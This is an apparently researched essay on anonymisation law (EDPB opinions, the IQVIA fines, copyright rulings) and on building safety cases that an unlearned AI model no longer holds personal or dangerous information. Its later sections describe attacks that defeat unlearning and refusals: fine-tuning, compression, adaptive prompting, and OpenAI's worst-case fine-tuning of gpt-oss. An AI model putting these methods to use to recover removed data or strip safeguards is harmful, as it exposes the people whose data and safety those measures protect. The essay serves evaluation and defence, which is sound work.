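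The UK Information Commissioner's Office recommends imagining a "motivated intruder" who starts with no prior knowledge of the people in the data but is determined to identify one of them. The intruder searches the internet and public records and questions people who might know more, but has no hacking skills and does not break the law.

An organisation can run this test by hiring someone to play the intruder, but the result goes out of date quickly because intruders' tools improve. Someone with no special skills can now use a web-searching agent like the one Lermen and colleagues built, so an organisation that passed the test a few years ago should repeat it with an agent.

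### The GDPR after *EDPS v SRB*

Under the GDPR, data are personal if someone could identify the person they relate to by "means reasonably likely to be used". The EU's Court of Justice excludes means that are illegal, are impossible in practice, or take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. Lawyers disagreed for years about whose means count.

The court addressed this in September 2025. The CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope* (2025) describes the case. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, was considering compensating former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and asked them for comments. It passed some of these to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each name with a code that only the agency could link to the name. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, objected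 that the agency had not told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

The court held that coded data are not always personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, so the same file can be personal for the sender and anonymous for the recipient. But Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data. The comments were personal for the agency at that point, so it should have named Deloitte as a recipient even if Deloitte could not identify who wrote them.

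This fits the idea of an attacker model, since the answer depends on what a particular party has and can do. Listing the parties is harder. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, attempted it in July in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft's possible attackers include rogue employees, neighbours, journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. They are much tougher than the UK's law-abiding intruder, although an organisation does not have to consider all of them in every case.

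The EDPB also rejects several common arguments for calling data anonymous:

- **Nobody would want to identify these people.** Motives are hard to establish and can change, and people sometimes identify someone by accident.
- **The law forbids it.** This usually counts, but not if there is evidence that the likely attackers ignore the law.
- **The contract forbids it.** A contract can only supplement technical protection, because the parties can change or ignore it.
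- **Almost everyone is protected.** If one person remains identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal unless the organisation handles that person's data separately.
- **The data passed a test when they were released.** If new techniques or new outside data make identification likely, the data become personal again.

The draft also includes a version of the comparison case. If someone can infer a fact about a person from a published dataset, the publisher can recreate the dataset without that person's record and check whether the inference still works. If it does, the inference does not count against the dataset.

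The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation are not final. The consultation was due to run until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

The definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that information should not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject this change. The EDPB's July draft, which applies the existing definition, treats data as personal for both the organisation and the recipient if the organisation is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who can identify the people in them. An organisation that relies on the Commission's proposed wording is therefore taking a legal risk.

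### Italy's fine of IQVIA

On September 23, 2026, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over a database that the company had called anonymous. The database held health information on about a million patients of 800 family doctors. *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an add-on in the doctors' software extracted the records and sent them to IQVIA. IQVIA paid for the doctors' software subscriptions and used the data for studies that drug companies requested.

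IQVIA argued that the names were gone and that the code replacing each one was a meaningless string. It had also commissioned two assessments from a company in its own group, and both rated the risk of re-identification as low. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that one of them used k-anonymity and gave a final risk value of 3, which IQVIA called a low threshold.

The Garante found this evidence inadequate. The EDPB's official summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), explains that each patient kept the same code over time. The code linked the patient's diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations, vaccinations, year of birth, sex and location. The Garante concluded that someone could single out patients, and potentially re-identify them, by reasonably available means.

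The Garante pointed out that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes, so a patient who shares a birth year, sex and area with others may still have a unique series of prescriptions. Narayanan and Shmatikov found the same weakness in the Netflix file. If the score of 3 was the value of k, even an attacker who knew only the attributes in the calculation could have up to a one-in-three chance of picking the right record.

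The database also contained information that directly identified about 3,370 patients, or roughly one in 300. Hennis explains that doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields. The add-on did not remove them, and IQVIA had not checked what the add-on extracted. A search of those fields for known patients' names would probably have exposed the problem.

IQVIA could not rely on the *SRB* ruling either. The Garante held that a company is responsible for the data from the moment they leave the doctor's computer if it chooses the software, pays for it and owns the resulting database. Such a company cannot claim to be a recipient that sees only codes.

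By Hennis's account, the Garante treated data as personal if someone could do any one of three things: single out a person, link records about them, or infer something new. The EDPB's draft is more lenient, because under it that only leads to further analysis. The difference probably did not matter for IQVIA, because the free text contained names, but it could decide a closer case.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, had already fined IQVIA €5 million over two similar databases. It, too, rejected the company's claim that the data were anonymous, according to its *Health data*. Stephenson Harwood's *Anonymisation through the eyes of the French data protection authority* (2026) reports the CNIL's example, in which someone could use public social media posts to identify a patient with a rare disease within minutes.

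The Garante gave IQVIA 120 days to comply with the GDPR if it wants to keep using the data. Otherwise the doctors themselves must anonymize the records. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

A similar database might be legal in the United States without patients' consent. HIPAA lets a hospital attach a lasting code to each patient's records if the code is not derived from information about the patient. The file could probably meet HIPAA's requirement to remove 18 types of identifiers if it had random codes, only the year of each visit, coarser locations, and free text with identifying details removed.

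### When an AI model counts as anonymous

A model's weights contain no database rows to inspect, so regulators needed a separate answer for AI. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position, which the board gave that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

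The EDPB disagreed with Hamburg. It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if the data no longer look like the original records. It concluded that regulators must judge each model separately. A model designed to provide personal data about the people it was trained on, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous.

Any other model has to meet two conditions. Taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, both of these must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

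1. the likelihood that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model;
2. the likelihood that someone obtains those data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

The first condition matters for unlearning. A filter on a chatbot's answers may help meet the second, but the EDPB notes that such measures may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. A developer that only suppresses a person's address would therefore probably fail the test if it published the weights. If only employees can use the model, a regulator may accept less testing.

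The EDPB expects a developer to support its claim with several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What a regulator may look for |
|---|---|
| Training data | How the developer chose its sources and filtered out personal data |
| Training method | Measures against memorisation, such as differential privacy |
| Checks on the work | Code reviews and internal or external audits |
| Attack tests | Membership and attribute inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction |
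| Test reports | Who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results |
| Risk assessment | The assumed attackers, the amount of training data relative to the model's size, and the remaining risks |

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a record works out the rest. Model inversion recovers typical or actual training examples from a model's outputs or weights.

The developer bears the burden of proof. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything. The EDPB also writes that successful tests "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

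The EDPB's list of attacks, which it calls non-exhaustive, does not include relearning or compression. Both have recovered information that ordinary questions did not reveal, so a developer who relies on unlearning should also test against them.

One objection is that this standard is too strict. It requires the risk to be insignificant for every person, and a developer cannot test everyone in a training set collected from the web. Knolle and colleagues found the most exposed people by training hundreds of small medical models, but nobody could afford to do that with large language models. Differential privacy could replace such tests, but only if ε is small and the guarantee covers all the text about a person.

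A lower standard would struggle to protect individuals, because a few people can be exposed even when the average risk is low. A developer that cannot meet the high standard may still use its model if it treats the model as containing personal data and complies with the GDPR.

The stronger complaint is that the EDPB's standard is vague. It sets no threshold, no minimum effort for the attacks and no rule for combining the results. The EDPB also says that no item on its list is conclusive, whether present or absent. Two regulators could therefore disagree about the same file. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, calls identifiability a "foundational yet contentious" criterion in EU law and asks whether a uniform approach is emerging.

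The opinion also leaves unclear how to treat a correct answer that the model could have worked out without the person's data. The comparison in the 2026 draft would settle many such cases in principle, but for a large model it would mean retraining it without that person's data. Tests on smaller models, or on invented people planted in the training data, are more practical substitutes.

Developers may have a further reason to claim that a model is anonymous. If a company trains a model on data it obtained unlawfully and then anonymizes the model, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later use, and that the original breach should not affect that use, as long as it involves no personal data. A successful unlearning claim could therefore keep a model in use that regulators might otherwise restrict, so regulators have good reason to examine such claims closely.

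### Two courts on whether a model contains its training works

Copyright courts have faced a similar question. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave answers that seem to conflict.

In Munich, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had produced large parts of them in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and do not store particular texts. The court held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the models must have memorised them. It considered a text that someone can reliably get back out of a model's weights to be a copy, even if the text exists there only as numbers. The ruling was open to appeal.

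Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The High Court rejected this argument, holding that a model that has never stored or reproduced the works is not a copy of them. In December 2025 the court gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

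The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich court had outputs that matched specific songs, while in London Getty accepted that the model did not store its photographs. The London judge therefore did not have to decide whether an attack could recover any of them. Neither ruling establishes whether AI models in general contain their training data.

The Munich court's reasoning is sound for long, distinctive texts, but it can only show that a text is in the weights, not that it is absent. A company could respond to such a ruling by blocking the output. A court that tested the model only with ordinary prompts would then find no evidence of copying, even if the lyrics were still in the weights.

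### Grading erasure by the attacker's effort

NIST's guidelines for wiping storage media, SP 800-88, avoid some of this vagueness. The institute revised them in September 2025. They define three grades of erasure by what an attacker would have to do:

- **Clear** protects against simple recovery with ordinary commands and software. Overwriting a disk through its normal interface is an example.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but may leave the disk usable.
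- **Destroy** gives the same protection and also makes the disk unusable, for example by shredding or melting it.

The difference between Clear and Purge matters for modern drives. A solid-state drive has spare storage that ordinary commands cannot reach, and old data may survive there after an overwrite. A laboratory that reads the chips directly may recover files that a check through the drive's normal interface would miss.

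One way to purge a drive is to encrypt everything on it from the start and later erase the key. Erasing the key takes seconds, but the encrypted data remain, so the claim that they cannot be recovered depends on the strength of the cipher and on every copy of the key being gone. For data that must stay secret for decades, an owner may prefer to destroy the drive as well.

The same grades would make claims about AI models clearer. Blocking an answer resembles Clear, because it stops someone who only uses the chatbot. A developer who publishes the weights needs something closer to Purge, which would have to withstand compression, changes to the activations and extensive further training. A disk's owner can check a wipe by reading the areas where data can be stored, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way, so a developer who claimed the higher grade would have to test it by attacking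 the model and comparing it with one that never had the information.

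## Assembling the evidence that a model no longer holds some information

A developer who has attacked a model must then turn the results into an argument that other people can check. Engineers call such an argument a safety case, and operators of nuclear plants and railways have written them for decades. Templates for AI systems put one claim at the top, divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each, so a reader can see which claims lose support if a piece of evidence proves wrong.

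The claim that a model no longer holds some information depends on four smaller claims: that the testers attacked the version people will use, that their attacks could have found the information if it had been there, that the attackers named in the claim could not do much better than the testers, and that the attacks recovered no more than they would have from a model without the information. The table lists eight steps that establish these points and shows how a reader can tell if a developer left one out.

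| Step | Sign that the developer skipped it |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the claim in five parts | No experiment could count against it |
| 2. Choose its strength | The announcement speaks of removal, but the testers only sent prompts |
| 3. Build the comparison case | Recovery scores appear with nothing to subtract from them |
| 4. Test the model as people will use it, compressed and with its tools | The results describe a research copy or an earlier version |
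| 5. Let attackers who know the method adapt to it | Only the designers attacked it, or only with standard attacks |
| 6. Plant secrets | Every attack failed, and nobody knows whether any of them works |
| 7. Report the worst item as well as the average | One average covers the whole forget set |
| 8. Say what would reopen the claim | The claim has no date or version number |

### The claim and its strength

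Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a claim that the model no longer holds some information must cover a wider range of attackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-model developer Z.AI, distinguishes four kinds: ordinary users, skilled developers with one server, professional teams, and groups with resources close to the developer's own. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A claim about published weights must therefore cover the most capable attacker who might share their work.

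*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of medium-sized open models, considers a weaker attacker, who prompts the model to learn how to make a weapon at home. The developers tested copies whose refusals they had disabled. None of the answers they examined gave enough information on its own to make a weapon, and none gave information that isn't already on the web. This is useful evidence about attackers who only send prompts, but anyone can also train the published weights further.

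A developer should write down the passing mark before running any tests. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the model met a fixed standard.

The claim can have one of four strengths, each of which needs different evidence.

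| Strength | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Not produced in normal use | A random sample of realistic questions, with rewordings and translations, put to the finished product |
| Not obtainable by prompting | The same, plus prompt attacks by people who know the unlearning method and whose attacks can find planted secrets |
| Not recoverable with the weights at a stated cost | All of this, plus compression, changes to the activations and further training up to that cost, by an outside team that repeats every attack on the comparison case |
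| No different from a model never trained on it | Retraining without the information, with records of the training, or differential privacy with a small ε that covers all of it |

The second strength can be enough for a company that keeps its weights private, but published weights need at least the third. Testing cannot establish the fourth for an approximate method, because finding no difference does not prove that there is none. The fourth also does not always imply the third, since a model that never saw a source may still infer its contents.

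### The comparison case

Retraining one of the largest models can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Diamant and colleagues. But if the information entered only in a late stage of training, the developer can retrain from the copy saved before that stage. In the OLMo 2 experiment, that stage made up about 1.2% of the training.

The comparison model does not have to match in every detail, as Banaei and colleagues found when they used one trained on the same data in a different order. A cruder substitute, such as a smaller model, can also help if the safety case explains how it differs. If the comparison model is good enough to release, the developer should release it and skip the unlearning.

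### The version people will use

Testers can get different results from the same weights with different safeguards. In autumn 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version without the model's usual separate filters rarely refused requests in one test of biological misuse, while the versions with full safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test.

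SecureBio found that one of the two layers of protection was barely working, which it would have missed if it had tested only the finished product. OpenAI changed the safeguards after the first round of tests, so a report on that round alone would have been out of date. These tests concerned refusals, but compression and search tools can also change the results of unlearning tests, so the safety case should list the exact versions and tools tested.

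### Attackers who know the method

In adaptive testing, attackers know how the defence works and can change their attack each time it fails. Feng and colleagues found that further training tended to bring back forgotten knowledge with fewer examples when those examples had the same format as the unlearning data. Testers who don't know that format may therefore overestimate how many examples an attacker needs.

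Outside testers usually break defences sooner than their designers do. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best defences that others have tested withstand only several hundred training steps. One step can process many examples, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. Still, a developer should not rely on a figure that only the defence's designers have measured.

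Testers can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. So Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, borrow the engineering practice of testing a structure under more stress than it will meet in use. They attacked 65 unlearned versions of one Llama model with five kinds of prompt attack and six attacks that change the weights or activations.

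On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two attacks that trained the model further recovered at least as much information as the best prompt attack. One model that had undergone unlearning with a form of circuit breaking scored 26% on dangerous biology questions when asked directly and 28% under the best prompt attack. It scored 66% after the best attack on its weights or activations, close to the original model's 70%.

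A developer who keeps the weights private can use further training as a safety margin. If further training recovers nothing, prompts probably won't either, and even if it recovers something, the model may still withstand prompts. However, this is only an observed pattern in one family of models. When the UK AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, the attack did better than further training on 5 of the 65 models. The testers also have to repeat the further training on the comparison case.

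A long list of failed attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because related attacks tend to fail together. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in success among the 11 attacks that Che and colleagues used. Testers also have to read the prompts that an automated attack writes. Diamant and colleagues dropped one such attack because its prompts often gave away part of the answer. Testers also need to check that the model still works after each attack. The toolkit *TamperBench* (2026) allows this by scoring both harmful answers and general ability.

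### Planted secrets

A failed attack is evidence that a model has lost information only if the same attack can find information that the testers know is there. To check this, they invent some facts, train a copy of the model on them and confirm that it can repeat them. They then train the copy to withhold those facts and run the attack. Refusal training only hides knowledge, so if the attack cannot find the invented facts, its failure to find the real information is weak evidence that the information is gone.

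The testers should hide the planted facts because an ordinary question would reveal unhidden ones. They should also plant some facts once and others many times, since a model usually holds repeated facts more firmly. Even so, the planted facts won't perfectly match the real information. An unlearning method may hide facts better than refusal training does, as NPO did in the tests by Łucki and colleagues. The attack would then find fewer of the real facts than of the planted ones.

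### When every attack fails

Suppose a company has erased 60,000 customers' addresses from a model. It picks 300 customers at random, attacks each address once and recovers none. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For n tries without a success, the general formula is

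upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A limit of 1% still allows the attack to recover 600 of the 60,000 addresses. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tries.

The formula assumes independent tries. If the company had instead attacked 30 addresses with ten similar prompts each, the ten prompts for each address would probably succeed or fail together. The company would then have only about 30 independent tries, and the limit would be 9.5%.

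The limit also covers only attacks like those the company tried. A real attacker keeps looking for a prompt that works, rather than picking one at random, and can then use it on every customer. An attacker can also repeat a weak attack. If each prompt independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing an address, 1,000 prompts have a 63% chance of revealing it at least once. One "try" should therefore mean everything the attacker described in the claim could do to get one person's address.

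Planted secrets help to correct for information that an attack misses. If an attack finds 60% of the planted secrets, the company should divide the 1% limit by 0.6, which means a better attack of the same kind could still recover up to 1.7% of the real addresses. The correction cannot account for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

### The most exposed items

The company should also report which addresses the attacks recovered most often, and whether those customers have something in common. If an attacker has a 1% chance of guessing each address, about three of the 300 guesses will be right by luck. Running the attack again from scratch helps to separate lucky guesses from real leaks, because a lucky guess has only a 1% chance of being right again. An address that the attack recovers every time, and never from the comparison model, is a real leak even if the average across all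 addresses is close to zero.

### What reopens the claim

Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model again after a material change to its training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. A published attack, cheaper computing or a customer who is allowed to train the model can also invalidate an old result, as one new attack did for HAWK. A claim should therefore expire on a fixed date even if the model stays the same.

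Developers sometimes have good reason to apply old test results to a model they have since trained further. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of gpt-oss with further training, it relied on its earlier worst-case tests because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. This was reasonable because, in those tests, OpenAI had trained gpt-oss much more directly towards dangerous capabilities. Reusing old results would be a mistake with an unlearned model, because even training on harmless general instructions can undo the unlearning.

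A developer cannot withdraw published weights when a claim about them no longer holds. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month. Releasing a model in stages gives testers time to find problems before the weights are published. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to selected security partners, then to a wider group through an online service, and later to everyone as weights.

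### OpenAI's worst-case test

In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible before publishing the weights. The best-documented example is OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss. OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" danger level, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

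*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker as a skilled team with good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The OpenAI team first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, and then trained separate versions on biology and cybersecurity tasks.

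The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four main tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". In SecureBio's separate tests, the biology version did about as well as o3 on average. Cybersecurity training made little difference, mostly because the model failed at general skills such as managing its time.

The attacker in this test was far stronger than in most studies of unlearning, and OpenAI stated its assumptions clearly. The closest comparison was o4-mini, a model of similar general ability with about twice as much biology in its training data. After OpenAI had trained both models to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology. The models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that cutting the biology data achieved little.

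Wallace and colleagues did not test training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by doing so. They also warn against judging a release only by how much it adds to existing models, because a series of small steps could still lead to a dangerous model. METR's review was also limited, because it took place under a nondisclosure agreement and METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days.

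Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Tse and colleagues now call these tests a necessary step.

### A worked example

Suppose a phone company has trained an assistant on support tickets and then used an unlearning method on the tickets of 60,000 former customers. It wants to publish the weights. Its draft claim is that an attacker who has the weights, knows a former customer's name and town, and spends up to $10,000 will recover that customer's street address at most one percentage point more often than from a model that never saw those former customers' tickets.

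The company used the tickets only in the last stage of training. Repeating that whole stage would cost too much, so the company repeats a tenth of it without the former customers' tickets. The resulting model is too poor to release but has learned the format of the tickets. The company then picks 300 former customers at random. To check the attacks, it also trains a copy of the assistant on tickets from 50 invented customers and teaches it to withhold their addresses.

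| Attack | Real addresses from the unlearned model (of 300) | Real addresses from the comparison model (of 300) | Planted addresses found (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Questions after 4-bit compression | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Adaptive prompting | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Further training by the company | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Further training by an outside team | 57 | 1 | 43 |

With web search switched on, both models find the same 38 addresses in an online directory. The company therefore limits the claim to the assistant without search.

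The company's own further training recovered only 9 of the 50 planted addresses, so its failure to recover the real ones is weak evidence for the draft claim, which had seemed safe after the first four attacks. The outside team, which knows the unlearning method, trains the model on current customers' tickets in the same format and recovers 57 addresses, or 19%, for $600. The same attack recovers only one address from the comparison model, so the training did not supply the other 56.

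This refutes the draft claim. At the same rate, an attacker could recover about 11,400 of the 60,000 addresses, mixed with wrong answers. The company keeps the weights private and makes only the second, weaker claim, that nobody can get the addresses by prompting.

Adaptive prompting recovered none of the 300, which gives an upper limit of 1%. Correcting for the 40% of planted addresses that it missed raises the limit to 1.7%, above the tolerance of 1%. To meet the tolerance, the company needs to test about 3 / (0.01 × 0.6) = 500 customers, so it tests another 200 and again recovers nothing.

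The average still doesn't show that the outside team did best on customers who had sent five or more tickets. Only 67 of the 500 customers are in that group, so the corrected limit for them is about 7%. The company can either test several hundred more customers from that group or state the higher figure.

The final claim is that, as of the test date, someone who can only send prompts to this version of the model without search can get at most 1% of the addresses, or 7% of those for customers with five or more tickets. These limits have 95% confidence and apply only to attacks like those tried. Part of the claim is that the weights still hold many of the addresses, so the company has to protect the weights as personal data. The claim lapses after six months, or sooner if the company changes the model, adds a tool or lets customers train it.

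### Objections

A safety case makes a limited claim about a named attacker, and a single successful attack can refute it. It does not have to prove that no attack exists, so the common objection that nobody can prove a negative does not apply. The claim becomes more believable when a skilled team that can find planted secrets tries to recover the information and fails. These failures cannot rule out a new kind of attack, so retraining the model without the information, or using a method with a proof, is a better choice for anyone who needs that assurance.

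Developers of the largest models can fairly say that they cannot afford to retrain one for every comparison. Repeating only a late stage of training is much cheaper, and using a pair of small models or a set of invented facts is cheaper still. If the information is spread throughout the main training data, none of these alternatives fully replaces retraining, and the developer should not claim the fourth strength.

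Publishing the details of attacks could also help people who want to recover the information. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by describing their training only in outline and keeping the dangerous versions of the model private. A developer can publish the access, cost and result of each attack and show the details to an outside reviewer. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, who may not be free to report everything. For example, OpenAI asked METR to delete a reference to differences between a draft and the published paper, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR did so and says that its conclusions did not change.

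The last objection is that a strict standard would discourage useful partial measures. Casper and colleagues point out that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the most a defence can do is make misuse harder. The four strengths allow for partial measures, since a developer can say that an attack costs $5,000 instead of $50 without saying that the information is gone. But the higher cost only helps if it stops someone. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A partial measure also may not satisfy the law, because Opinion 28/2024 treats a model as anonymous only if the risk of extracting personal data is insignificant.
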